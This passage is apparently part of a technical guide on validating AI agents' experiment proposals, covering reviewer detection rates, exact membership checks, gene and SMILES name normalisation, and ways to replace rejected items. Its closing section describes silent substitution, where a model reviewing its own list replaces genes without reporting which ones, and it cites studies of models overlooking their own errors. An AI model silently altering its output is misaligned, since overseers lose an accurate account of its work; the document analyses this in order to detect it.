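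A good share of the lists, perhaps half, should contain no errors. If every list had contained errors, the letter-rule experiment could have missed how often GPT-5.1 rejected valid words.

The test must use the same review prompt as the harness. *RubricEval* (2026) found that judges were less accurate when they checked many criteria in one pass than when each criterion had its own query, so a detection rate measured with separate queries would overstate how many errors a review of all four rules at once would catch. If the review prompt returns a corrected list, the harness must save the original list before the review and score the verdict against it.

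If a list has one invalid gene and the reviewer flags a valid one instead, that counts as one miss and one false alarm. If the program can't read a reply, the violations in that list count as missed. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) uses this convention for engineering problems with planted flaws. Dropping unreadable replies would make an unreliable reviewer look better.

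Each rule needs its own detection rate and false-alarm rate, because an average can hide a complete failure on one rule. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested models on 145 errors in scientific manuscripts. Given only the text, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of the invalid statistical claims and p-value errors, 36% of the numeric contradictions and none of the reversed trends. A reviewer checking a gene list could likewise catch most duplicates but miss most genes that aren't in the library.

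It also helps to check some lists several times. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models could find flaws in chains of reasoning, and repeated each query five times for a subset of cases. Omissions were the hardest flaw to detect, and the models' answers about them also varied between calls.

### How many violations to plant

Suppose a reviewer catches all of the planted violations. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the miss rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent tries is $(1-p)^n$. The largest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time satisfies

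$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, if there are no misses in $n$ tries, the miss rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Medical researchers use it for side effects they looked for and didn't see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and warns that finding no events doesn't prove a treatment is safe.

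If the reviewer catches all 60 planted violations, the bound on the miss rate is 5%. The tester can then claim a detection rate of at least 95%, which in the earlier example leaves a bad item in 22% of batches. Showing 99.8% detection requires a bound of 0.2%, so the reviewer must catch $3/0.002 = 1{,}500$ violations without a miss. With one miss, the test needs about 2,370 violations, and with two, about 3,150. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the test needs about 2,300 violations even with no misses.

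If the tester wants the same guarantee for every rule, these numbers apply to each rule separately. They also assume that each planted violation is an independent test. Planting five violations in each of 300 lists gives 1,500 violations, but a reviewer that skims one list may miss all five. Planting one violation per list is safest. Otherwise, the tester should treat each list as a unit when calculating the uncertainty, much as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends grouping a judge's errors by question.

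Anyone who changes the model or the review prompt has to start again, because the old result belongs to the old reviewer.

### The model's own mistakes

A reviewer could catch every planted violation and still miss the ones the model produced itself. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then judge in a separate query whether each answer was correct. For 1,929 of the questions, they also showed it wrong answers written by GPT-4o.

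| Wrong answer | Share that Gemma accepted as correct |
|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% |
| Planted, plausible | 31% |
| Planted, on the topic but clearly wrong | 11% |
| Planted, unrelated | 2% |

It accepted at least 97% of correct answers throughout. It detected 98% of planted unrelated answers but only 41% of Gemma's own errors, so a test that used only unrelated answers would have greatly overstated detection of those errors. If a gene reviewer had the same two detection rates, the batch formula would predict 90% clean batches using the 98% rate, but 5% using the 41% rate.

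This doesn't show that Gemma was lenient toward itself, because it had failed every question behind its own wrong answers but could answer many of the questions that came with planted wrong answers. Missing knowledge matters less in a gene review that shows the model both lists, but the model may still overlook the same gene twice. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen et al.) reports that models judged set membership worst on candidates they had generated themselves, which is close to the situation here.

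Models also correct errors less often in their own output than in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested the same errors in both places and found that the "blind spot", meaning errors that models corrected in the message but not in their output, averaged 64.5% and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), so the models could often find the error once prompted to look again.

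Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested explicit reviews of code patches. When a model rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the model gave the rating in answer to a follow-up question, and to 0.89 when it wrote the patch and the rating in one reply. DriftBench's models also wrote their checklists in this one-reply format. When the reviewer rated another model's patches in the same two formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Simply telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference.

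In a test with planted violations, as in that last comparison, the reviewer didn't write the list. The test can therefore make a same-conversation review look reliable when it isn't. Reviewing in a fresh conversation should remove most of this problem, but the model may still miss the kinds of errors it tends to make.

To collect the model's own violations, the harness can save every raw batch before any review or repair and mark the errors with code. The tester then runs the review as it would run in practice, in the same conversation if that is where it would normally happen. The batches should include late rounds, when violations are more common. If 5% of items are invalid, collecting 1,500 violations takes about 300 batches of 100. Many of these violations will probably be the same few genes repeated across runs, so the effective sample is smaller than 1,500.

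Testing a model that breaks the rules in only 0.1% of items would take 15,000 batches, which is impractical. The tester can instead take genes that the model wrongly proposed in past runs and plant them in new lists. These are harder to spot than random genes, although the reviewer still won't have written the list itself. The tester should keep the results for planted and self-produced violations separate, and use the detection rate for self-produced violations in the batch formula.

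## Checking the list with code

About twenty lines of code can check a batch against all four rules. The code compares names exactly, so most of its errors come from its input: two names for one gene, an incomplete record of past tests, or a list that lost some entries before reaching the code.

### The procedure

The harness stores the allowed set $A$ and the tested set $T$ with every name in a standard form. The function `normalise` converts each name in the reply to the same form, and returns nothing if it can't identify the name.

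```
check(reply, A, T, k):
    entries = parse(reply)
    first_seen = empty table
    valid = 0
    for each entry, numbered i = 1, 2, 3, ...:
        name = normalise(entry)
        reasons = empty list
        if name is nothing:
            add "name not recognised" to reasons
        else:
            if name is not in A:
                add "not in the allowed set" to reasons
            if name is in T:
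                add "already tested" to reasons
            if name is in first_seen:
                add "duplicate of entry " + first_seen[name] to reasons
            else:
                first_seen[name] = i
        if reasons is empty:
            valid = valid + 1
        output i, entry, name, reasons
    output number of entries, k, valid
```

An entry can break several rules at once, so the program records every violation instead of stopping at the first. It also separates names it doesn't recognise from names that are real but not allowed, since the published benchmarks count the two differently.

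Given the reply C, E, M, C from the letter example, with A to L allowed and B, E and H tested, the program prints:

```
1  C  valid
2  E  already tested
3  M  not in the allowed set
4  C  duplicate of entry 1
entries: 4   wanted: 4   valid: 1
```

What the harness should do about the three bad entries is a separate decision.

The check takes little compute because most programming languages store a set as a hash table, which uses a name to calculate where to look for it. Each gene needs three lookups, one in each of the two sets and one among the earlier entries, so a batch of 100 genes needs 300, however many names the sets hold.

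The guarantee is exact but conditional. If $\nu$ is the normalising function, the program finds out whether

$$\nu(b) \in \nu(A) \quad \text{and} \quad \nu(b) \notin \nu(T)$$

for each entry $b$. It makes no mistakes about that. Its verdict is also correct for the real items if both stored sets are correct and $\nu$ gives two names the same form exactly when they refer to the same item. When $\nu$ gets this wrong, the effect depends on the rule:

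| Error in the names | Membership rule | Exclusion rule |
|---|---|---|
| One item keeps two names | rejects an allowed item | passes a repeat |
| Two items end up with one name | passes an item that isn't allowed | rejects an untested item |

### Genes that change their names

The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC) approves one symbol for each human gene and sometimes replaces it. *Genenames.org* (Seal, Braschi and colleagues, 2025) describes several recent changes. *BVES*, short for "blood vessel epicardial substance", became *POPDC1* because the gene is not specific to blood vessels. The placeholder *C9orf64* became *QNG1*, after the enzyme the gene encodes.

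If a library file still uses the old name *C9orf64* and the model proposes the same gene under its new name, *QNG1*, a plain text comparison rejects a gene that the laboratory could have tested. If someone has updated the library from *BVES* to *POPDC1* but the list of tested genes still has the old name, a different error can occur. When the model proposes *POPDC1*, the check finds it in the library, doesn't find it among the tested genes, and accepts a gene that the laboratory has already tested.

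Invalid gene symbols are more common in older files. In *HGNChelper*, Oh, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2022) examined 2,044 public files that list the genes on laboratory measurement platforms. About 3% of the symbols were invalid in recent files, about 20% in files from 2010, and 30–40% in the oldest files, from 2002–03. Their correction program raised the overall share of valid symbols from 79% to 92%. Many of the remaining symbols were names it could not translate, such as withdrawn symbols, commercial product codes and genes from other species.

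The HGNC also gives each gene a number that stays the same when the symbol changes, and Seal and colleagues advise databases to track genes by that number. If `normalise` converts both *BVES* and *POPDC1* to HGNC:1152, the code will now detect the repeat.

Some official identifiers work less well. Juszczak, Pareek and colleagues (2025), in *Protein-coding genes in humans and model mammals (mouse, rat and pig)*, found 1,501 human gene symbols with more than one identifier in Ensembl, a major genome database. Nearly all of these arose because Ensembl also assigns identifiers to copies of genes on provisional pieces of the genome. When the researchers counted only identifiers on chromosomes, 29 such symbols remained. A harness that used all the Ensembl identifiers could therefore treat one gene as two.

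One name can also belong to two genes. Juszczak and colleagues found that 539 official human gene symbols are also synonyms of other genes. They estimate that ambiguous names, including synonyms that several genes share, could cause confusion about 18% of human genes. *FHL1*, for example, is one gene's approved symbol and an alias of *CFH*. If an old results file used *FHL1* to mean *CFH*, the harness would mark *FHL1* as tested instead of *CFH*. It would then reject the untested *FHL1* and pass *CFH*, which has already been tested.

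A 2026 cancer paper, *An Endothelial Address for the Sphingosine 1-Phosphate Axis*, gives a sensible order for resolving names. The researchers matched every source to one HGNC table, dated 18 August 2026. They searched for each name among approved symbols, then previous symbols, then aliases, and stopped at the first level with a match. If a name matched more than one gene, they kept all the candidates and flagged the name as ambiguous. A harness can do the same and report flagged names as "not recognised" instead of guessing. This would not catch the *FHL1* mistake, though, because the search stops once it finds the approved symbol.

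Spreadsheets can also corrupt gene names, as when Excel turns the gene *DEC1* into the date "1-DEC". According to *The importance of being the HGNC*, the committee changed the symbols of 27 genes to prevent this, including *MARCH1*, which is now *MARCHF1*. The article also cites a study that found such errors in about a fifth of published datasets. If someone opens and saves the list of tested genes in a spreadsheet, a gene that has become a date will no longer match its own name, and the check will accept that gene if the agent proposes it again.

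Two quick tests can reveal many of these problems before the first round. First, the normalised library should have as many entries as the original, because a lower number means that `normalise` has merged some. Second, every tested gene should appear in the allowed set, unless the laboratory has since removed it. This test would fail if a gene was recorded as *BVES* when tested but the library lists it only as *POPDC1*.

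### Letter case, molecules and mixtures

Ignoring letter case is mostly harmless for human and mouse genes. Juszczak and colleagues tested bioDBnet, an online tool that is case-sensitive. It found nothing for the mouse gene *ttr*, whose official spelling is *Ttr*, and returned different genes for *Cklf* and *CKLF*. A case-sensitive check would likewise reject valid genes because of their capitalization.

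In FlyBase, the fruit-fly gene database, the case of a gene name's first letter shows whether researchers first named the gene for a recessive or a dominant mutation. A program that converts these names to lower case discards that distinction and could merge two genes.

Case matters even more in SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text. Weininger's manual chapter *SMILES - A Simplified Chemical Language* explains that a lower-case "c" stands for a carbon atom in an aromatic ring. So `c1ccccc1` is benzene and `C1CCCCC1` is cyclohexane. If the harness had already tested benzene and compared strings in lower case, it would reject cyclohexane as a repeat.

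SMILES also allows many spellings of one molecule. `OCC`, `C(O)C` and `CCO` are all ethanol, so an agent could propose ethanol three times without repeating a string. When drug-design agents in *SMDD-Bench* proposed failed molecules again, a plain text lookup could have missed the repeats for this reason. Chemistry software solves most of this problem with a "canonicalisation" algorithm, which turns every valid spelling of a molecule into one standard string, here `CCO`. The harness should run the same algorithm on the allowed set, the tested set and the batch.

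A chemist has to choose the rules that `normalise` applies in some cases. The compounds 2-pyridone and 2-pyridinol are two forms of one structure that differ in where a hydrogen atom sits, and SMILES gives them different strings. L-alanine and D-alanine, which are mirror images, also have different strings. If an old record says only "alanine", the program can't tell whether a proposal for L-alanine is a repeat.

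Combinations need a standard order. BayBE's *Constraints*, part of the documentation for an experiment-planning library, describes a mixture of up to three solvents. The same three solvents can be listed in six orders that all describe one experiment. Sorting them by name leaves a single order, as long as each amount stays with its solvent. The gene pairs in BioDiscoveryAgent have no amounts, so they only need to be sorted.

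Listing water twice in a mixture is the same as listing it once with the combined amount, and a solvent with an amount of zero isn't part of the mixture. The harness should therefore add up the amounts of repeated ingredients, remove ingredients with zero amounts and then sort the rest. This assumes that the order of mixing doesn't affect the result. If it does, sorting would treat different experiments as the same and reject some that nobody has run.

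### Keeping the tested set

The check must read the set of tested items from the harness's record, because a prompt or a model's summary may leave items out. In the phone-agent loops, the prompt showed only eight attempts, so a check that relied on it would have passed every repeat of an older attempt.

A table of results is not enough either, because some experiments have no result yet and others never produce one. If the laboratory is still working on one batch when the agent proposes the next, none of the first batch's genes will be in the table. Failed runs will be missing too. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) studies agents in a simulated laboratory where about 15% of accepted orders fail at random. At that rate, about 15 genes in a batch of 100 would have no result, and a check against the results table would treat them as new.

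The record should therefore give each item a state:

| State | Has a result? | What the check reports |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | yes | already tested |
| In progress | no | in progress |
| Failed run | no | tried, no result |
| Proposed, but never sent to the laboratory | no | no violation of the exclusion rule |

The first three belong in $T$. A failed run may be worth retrying, since a random failure is not evidence about the item, but the harness should schedule the retry deliberately. If the check kept no record of failed runs, an item that always fails could come back in every round.

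Existing software makes similar distinctions, though its defaults may not match the exclusion rule. BayBE's *Campaigns* describes separate switches for candidates that are already measured, already recommended or still pending. For a finite list of candidates, the defaults block recommended and pending candidates but allow measured ones. An item whose result was imported from an earlier screen counts as measured but not as recommended, so BayBE could still suggest it.

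BayBE doesn't support these exclusions for continuous quantities such as temperature, because there are infinitely many candidates. An exact lookup would also be of little use, since it would treat 150.0 and 150.1 degrees as different experiments. A rule against proposals that are too similar needs a different check.

The harness should save a batch as "in progress" before sending it to the laboratory. If it saved the batch only after the results arrived, a crash before then would leave no record of the experiments under way. The harness should also reload the record before each check, because a copy from the start of the campaign lacks every gene tested since.

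### Entries that never reach the check

The program can check only the entries that the parser extracts. Suppose a model returns 100 genes, three of which break a rule, and the parser fails to read those three. The check reports 97 valid genes and no violations. The batch looks three genes short, so a reader will probably conclude that the model miscounted.

Gene names are easy to parse incorrectly. A parser that accepts only capital letters and digits would split *C20orf27* into "C20" and "27", and *RXFP1-AS1*, an RNA gene, into "RXFP1" and "AS1". The second error is worse because *RXFP1* is a real gene, so the check could approve a gene that the model never proposed. Juszczak and colleagues found a similar error in Ensembl's search tool. A stray space in one rat gene's name made the tool read it as two names and link them to two other genes.

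Name-matching tools can also drop names that match nothing, which are the most important ones for a membership check to report. HGNC's *Multi-symbol checker help* describes a switch that keeps these names in the online checker's results. With the switch off, they don't appear.

The safest method is to ask the model for one name per line in a marked block and treat every non-empty line as an entry, so the parser doesn't need a rule for recognizing gene names. The harness can count the lines separately and check that each has one verdict.

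If entries can still go missing, the researcher needs a rule for scoring them. In a one-round test of how often models repeat measurements, Karim and Keon counted missing lines and names with impossible letters as new candidates, so their repeat rates are, if anything, too low.

### When a repeat is worth making

The exclusion rule rules out every repeat. This is correct in benchmarks that look up results from a completed screen, because a second lookup returns the same number. In a real experiment, a second measurement usually returns a slightly different number, so a repeat can show whether a high reading was luck. Averaging $n$ independent readings divides the standard error by $\sqrt{n}$.

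Karim and Keon's October 2026 study measured how agents choose between repeating measurements and testing new candidates. Each candidate is a string of four letters from a 20-letter alphabet, so there are 160,000 in total. Each has a hidden true value, and readings vary around it with a standard deviation of 7.3%. An agent gets 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four. Only the top 7% of candidates work at all, and the simulator rejects orders for the others and prompts the agent for replacements. The agent's score is the true value of the one candidate it names at the end.

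The researchers used three sets of true values. They generated one, "the grid", and took the other two from published measurements of the proteins GB1 and PhoQ. They scrambled the letters in those two so that models could not answer from memory. The best candidate in each set is worth 8.76. The agents had no tools and saw only the task and the history of their orders. For comparison, a simple script tried one-letter changes to its best candidate and repeated its best measurement a fixed number of times per round. The researchers chose the number of repeats that worked best for each set.

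| | Grid: repeats | Grid: final pick | GB1: repeats | GB1: final pick | PhoQ: repeats | PhoQ: final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 | 63% | 1.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 | 64% | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 | 90% | 0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 | 24% | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 | 15% | 1.72 |
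| Simple script | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 | 1% | 2.05 |

Banning repeats would have lowered the script's results on the grid. Its average pick was worth 7.71 with no planned repeats and 7.87 with one per round. Part of that gain came from avoiding rejections, since a repeat always uses a candidate already known to work. But one repeat per round still raised the result from 7.79 to 7.95 when rejections carried no penalty.

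On the two proteins, GB1 and PhoQ, the script did best with no planned repeats, and each added repeat made its pick worse. The effect of repeats depends on how close the best candidates are to each other. On the grid, the tenth-best candidate is 0.32 noise standard deviations below the best, compared with 2.95 on GB1 and 6.80 on PhoQ. If the gap is $d$ standard deviations and the noise is about equal for both candidates, one reading of each puts them in the wrong order with probability $\Phi(-d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. That is about 41% on the grid, 2% on GB1 and practically zero on PhoQ. At eight times the original noise, however, one repeat per round raised the script's GB1 result from 3.60 to 4.20.

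So the right number of repeats depends on the experiment, and a model's own choices are a poor guide to it. On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash tested an average of only 3.9 different candidates per campaign, and DeepSeek V3.1 tested 2.4. In the one-round test, Karim and Keon told the three models that repeat most that the readings were exact, which makes a repeat pointless, but repeats still made up 24–56% of the models' choices. On the grid, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated too little, and its final pick rested on a single reading in 78% of campaigns.

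These shares come from bare agents, and the three models with the most repeats had their reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, Opus 4.7 still spent 69% of its grid measurements on repeats, and Gemini 2.5 Flash spent 82%. The best number of repeats won't carry over directly to a real laboratory, because real rounds often use plates with 96 or 384 wells, and making a new variant usually costs more than measuring an old one again.

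A strict limit on repeats can also replace one problem with another. Karim and Keon planned to test one but withdrew it after trial runs, because the agents responded by proposing new names that mostly didn't work. In a gene screen, a model that can't repeat a gene might name more genes outside the library. A list of ten untried candidates worked better, cutting the share of repeats on the grid by 18 to 31 percentage points in the three models that repeated most.

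A laboratory that wants some repeats can ask for them separately. Let $N$ be the new items in the batch, $R$ the repeats, and $r$ the number of repeats that the researcher allows. The exclusion rule becomes

$$N \cap T = \varnothing, \qquad R \subseteq T, \qquad |R| \le r$$

and the membership rule still applies to both lists. The code can then distinguish a planned repeat from an accidental one, which it can't do if the model mixes them in a single list. If the laboratory wants three readings of one gene, the model should give the name once with the number 3, so that the duplicate rule still works.

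### What to log

Another person should be able to run the check again and get the same verdicts. For each batch, the harness should save:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The raw reply, unedited | shows whether the parser lost or changed an entry |
| The parsed list, in order | shows exactly what the program checked |
| The allowed set, with its date | the contents of a library file can change |
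| The tested set at the moment of the check | it grows after every round |
| The code and the naming table, with their versions | a gene's standard name depends on both |
| Every verdict and its reasons, plus the number requested | lets the reader compare the old result with the new one |

The log should record the date of the HGNC table used, because the latest table keeps changing. It had 44,476 genes on 3 September 2025 and 45,040 approved records on 18 August 2026. The committee also reclassifies genes. It once listed *SSU72P2* as a pseudogene, a non-working copy of another gene, but now lists it as a protein-coding gene called *SSU72L2*. If the allowed set is "all human protein-coding genes", whether this gene passes depends on the table's date. The HGNC keeps old tables available for download, so the date is enough to recover the right one.

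Karim and Keon show how useful a complete log can be. They rebuilt the grid campaigns of four of their models from the saved orders, and used a campaign only if every outcome and reading matched the original, which was true of all of them. They could then change the last round of each campaign and calculate the result without calling the model again.

Unlike a laboratory experiment, a list check has no noise, so it can be repeated exactly. If someone notices that the program treated *BVES* and *POPDC1*, two names for the same gene, as different genes, they can correct the naming table, rerun the check on every saved reply and see which batches contained a repeat.

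## Replacing rejected items without hiding the change

If the check rejects six genes out of 100, the harness has to do something about the six empty places. It can get more names from the model, choose names itself or leave the places empty. These options differ in cost and in who ends up choosing the genes:

| Method | Who picks the new item | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | the model | may take many calls |
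| Ask for more than needed | the model | the extra names may be weaker choices |
| Restrict what the model can write | the model, from a forced choice | can favour items the model hardly wanted |
| Take the nearest untested item | a program | depends on how the program measures "near" |
| Fill at random | chance | few hits |
| Accept a short batch | nobody | fewer results per round |

### Asking again

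The harness can send the model the rejected entries with the reason each one failed, and request the same number of replacements. It should keep the accepted entries rather than request a whole new list, because the model might drop good genes or introduce new mistakes.

Suppose each new name is valid with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that all $k$ places are filled after $j$ calls, counting the first, is

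$$\bigl(1-(1-q)^j\bigr)^k$$

Having a 99% chance of filling a batch of 100 genes takes four calls if 90% of the proposed names are valid, and twelve if 55% are. Having Claude Sonnet read one of Wainrib and colleagues' prompts cost about 12 cents at the prices they give, so twelve calls would cost about $1.50 per round, which is probably trivial compared with the cost of testing 100 genes.

The independence assumption is optimistic because, in the study of many simultaneous rules, models tended to fail the same way on each attempt. A model that has run out of valid items to propose will run out again on the next call. Gupta and colleagues left BioDiscoveryAgent out of their molecule experiments because nothing restricts it to molecules in the library, so it would have needed many retries to fill a batch.

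The harness needs a limit on retries and a plan for what to do when it reaches that limit. BioDiscoveryAgent adds a summary of the remaining genes to the prompt, which makes valid names easier to find but also influences which genes the model picks. Because the summary covers many pathways, a model that had been concentrating on one might spread its last picks more widely than it otherwise would.

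### Asking for more than needed

The harness can also ask for extra names at the start, then keep the first 100 valid ones. If it asks for $n$ names, the chance of getting at least $k$ valid ones is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} q^i (1-q)^{n-i}$$

The table shows how many names to request for a 99% chance of 100 valid ones:

| Share of names that are valid | Names to request | Valid names on average |
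|---|---|---|
| 90% | 120 | 108 |
| 55% | 212 | 117 |
| 40% | 298 | 119 |

The 55% row is close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's average when it received results. At the same prices, the extra 112 names would cost about a cent. That is far less than eleven more calls would cost, because the model processes the long prompt only once.

An average can mislead here, however, because the error rate can change between rounds. Sonnet 4.5 made no membership errors in the first round, so the extra names would have been unnecessary. From the sixth round on, only about 40% of its names were valid. At that rate, a request for 212 names would produce about 85 valid ones on average and reach 100 only about 2% of the time. The harness should base the number of names it requests on the most recent round's rate, with some margin in case the rate is still falling.

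If each name has a 90% chance of being valid, a list of 120 names has a 99% chance of including at least 100 valid ones. That chance drops to just under 90% if the valid rate still averages 90% but varies between replies with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Longer lists may also have a lower valid share, because the model has more chances to repeat itself and has to include names it would have left off a shorter list.

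If the agent is told to list the strongest candidates first, as in Edwards and colleagues' prompt, the harness should take valid names in order, because a random selection from the surplus would discard the ranking. Even so, the last few names will rank lower than they would have if every name had been valid.

*Principia* uses a small version of this method. When the model proposes several candidates for one place, the harness takes the first that is valid and untested. With three independent proposals, each acceptable 55% of the time, at least one would be acceptable 91% of the time. If all the valid candidates are repeats, the harness accepts one anyway and reuses its recorded score, which uses none of the experimental budget but produces nothing new.

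### Restricting what the model can write

A third method makes invalid names impossible to write. A language model produces one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program running the model picks one. With *token masking*, that program first sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, then scales up the rest so that they add up to one:

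$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)\,m(t)}{\sum_s p(s)\,m(s)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$, and $m(t)$ is 1 if the token can continue an allowed name and 0 if it can't. To compute $m$, the program stores the untested names as a tree that branches wherever two names differ. For each new name, it starts at the root and follows the branch that matches what the model has written so far. Once a name is complete, the program removes it from the tree so the model can't write it twice. The program can also block the end of the list until there are 100 names. These steps enforce all four rules as long as the allowed and tested sets use the same name for each gene.

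The drawback is that the program blocks tokens without looking ahead. The library in Wainrib and colleagues' study contains *MED12*, *MED14* and *MED17* but not *MED18*. Suppose a model gives *MED18* a probability of 59%, *TAF5* 40% and *MED17* 1%, and writes each name as a stem followed by a digit. The stem "MED1" then has a probability of 60%, and the program allows it because some valid names start that way. The program blocks the "8" only after the model has written "MED1", when it is too late to switch to *TAF5*.

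| | *MED18* | *MED17* | *TAF5* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model wants | 59% | 1% | 40% |
| Reject invalid names and draw again | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Token masking | 0% | 60% | 40% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how masking can turn the model's least probable gene into its most frequent choice. The output looks like an ordinary pick, and a check against the rules would pass it. If the harness has access to the probabilities, it should log how much probability the mask removed at each step and flag any name where the amount was large.

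Anyone running an open model can add a mask directly. With a commercial model, the harness may only be able to send a schema, a formal description of the reply, and rely on the provider to enforce it. The schema would list the permitted values and require all items to be different. A provider might accept a schema without enforcing every part of it, or handle a list of ten names but not one of 8,000.

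A few test requests will show which rules the provider enforces. The tester can permit only the letters A to L and prompt the model to return Z, then require every item to be different and prompt it to write C four times. If Z or a second C comes back, the schema doesn't enforce the corresponding rule. The tester should then repeat both requests with the full library, and again whenever the model or the service changes. The ordinary check should still run on every batch, since it takes very little compute.

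### Letting a program choose

A program can replace each rejected gene with the most similar one that is still untested. It represents each gene as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and picks the untested gene whose embedding is closest. This works for a rejected gene that has already been tested or isn't in the library, as long as someone has computed its embedding, but an invented name may not have one.

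The program has to exclude tested genes before it searches. According to Gupta and colleagues, BioDiscoveryAgent's similarity tool keeps no record of which genes the agent has explored, so the same query always returns the same genes.

Similar genes are sometimes good replacements. The names that Sonnet 4.5 proposed from outside the library included *MED18*, *EXOSC1* and *KDM3A*. Wainrib and colleagues trace campaigns on one image feature, for which 1.9% of the library's genes are hits. In those campaigns, 2 of the 17 tested genes in the *MED* family were hits, as was 1 of 5 in the *EXOSC* family. None of the 10 *KDM* genes tested in one campaign was a hit. A gene from the same family would therefore have been a good replacement for *MED18* but a poor one for *KDM3A*, though these counts are very small.

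Random filling needs no embeddings and favors no gene family. It finds few hits, averaging 11 per 1,000 genes in the same study, but one hit can occasionally lead to others in the same family. In one traced campaign, the first *KLK* gene the agent tested, in the sixth round as part of a "diverse" group, was a hit. Two rounds later, the agent tested ten more *KLK* genes and found three more hits. A randomly chosen gene could start a similar search.

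If data from past screens are available, a program can replace rejected genes with those that were most often hits in earlier screens. In Edwards and colleagues' benchmark, choosing genes this way found 14.9% of the hits, compared with 4.9% for random selection. But 99.1% of the hits it found were genes that most cells need to survive. Such genes are hits in many screens and may reveal little about the question being studied.

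The last option is to test fewer genes. This happened in Edwards and colleagues' example prompt, where the model was supposed to supply exactly 100 genes but the history after the first round contains 99. A short batch is the option most faithful to what the model proposed. If the laboratory pays per gene, it can save the money or use the places in a later round. If it pays per plate, even a random gene would be better than an empty place.

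Benchmarks can make short batches look worse or better than they are. The same study's enrichment factor is the ratio of hits found to hits expected by chance. It counts an empty place as a pick but excludes real genes that the screen never measured. Suppose 1% of genes are hits, and an agent fills 80 of 100 places with library genes, four of which are hits. If the other 20 places stay empty, its score is $4/(100 \times 0.01) = 4$. If the harness fills them with unmeasured genes, the score rises to $4/(80 \times 0.01) = 5$, although the agent has found no more hits. Anyone comparing scores therefore needs to know how each harness handles empty places.

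### A valid list can be a poor one

In LLMNN, a method from Gupta and colleagues, the model names only five starting genes, so the program chooses most of the batch from the start. The program divides the batch equally among the five. In a batch of 128, the model directly names less than 4% of the genes.

To find out how much those five names mattered, the researchers ran the same program with random starting genes. The table shows average hits after five rounds, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the model. In the last column, Claude named the whole batch itself and could query the same similarity data through a tool.

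| Dataset | Random genes | Random starting genes, program fills the batch | Claude's starting genes, program fills the batch | Claude names the whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 23.8 | 76.0 | 179.4 | 65.2 |
| IFNG | 26.0 | 53.6 | 95.2 | 83.6 |
| Carnevale | 35.0 | 44.6 | 68.2 | 38.6 |
| Sanchez | 32.2 | 36.8 | 63.6 | 45.8 |
| Sanchez Down | 34.6 | 29.4 | 47.2 | 60.0 |

Replacing the model's five starting genes with random ones cut the hits by 35–58%, so those five names contributed a lot. The program also contributed on IL2, where it found three times as many hits from random starting genes as a purely random search. On Sanchez Down, however, the program did worse than Claude alone.

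The measure of similarity also affects the result. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to search for molecules with high ionisation energy, LLMNN found 119.8 hits with embeddings from a chemistry model and 169 with OpenAI's general text embeddings. Changing the embeddings affected more than the filling, but the difference shows that whoever picks the embedding influences what the laboratory tests.

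Edwards and colleagues later compared LLMNN with newer models. They also included the agent from Wainrib and colleagues that keeps a written list of hypotheses. Both agents have repair built into the harness, and both kept their shortfall, roughly the share of picks outside the screen's library, below 1%:

| Method | Shortfall | Share of all hits found |
|---|---|---|
| LLMNN | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| Hypothesis-tracking agent | 0.9% | 14.5% |
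| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.6% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0% | 25.2% |
| Gemini for three rounds, then a trained ranking program | 7.6% | 27.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.2% | 15.7% |

The two repaired agents had the cleanest lists and found the fewest hits. Even Kimi, which seems to have left about half of its places empty or filled them with invented names, found more. These results don't show that repair does harm, because Edwards and colleagues don't name the model behind the two repaired agents, and a weaker model could explain much of the gap. The hypothesis-tracking agent found 2.8 times as many hits as expected by chance, close to the 2.9 times reported in its own paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol found more hits, at 4.7 and 4.8 times the chance level.

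The best method in the table also leaves most of the choice to a program. Gemini picks the first three batches, and then a model trained on 1,349 past screens ranks all the candidates and takes the top 100 untested ones. This program can't repeat a gene either. Its shortfall is higher only because, like random selection in that benchmark, it chooses from a pool shared by all the screens. So a program that fills a batch can produce a very good list if it ranks the genes well.

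### Who changed the list?

Silent substitution, or replacing an item without reporting it, can happen when the model reviews its own list, a critic edits the list, or the harness fills gaps left by rejected items.

The self-check in Wainrib and colleagues' prompt makes it easy to hide replacements, because the model returns only its final 100 genes in a marked block, with no place for the rejected ones. Unless the model writes out its corrections before the block, nobody can tell how many genes it replaced or which ones it originally proposed.

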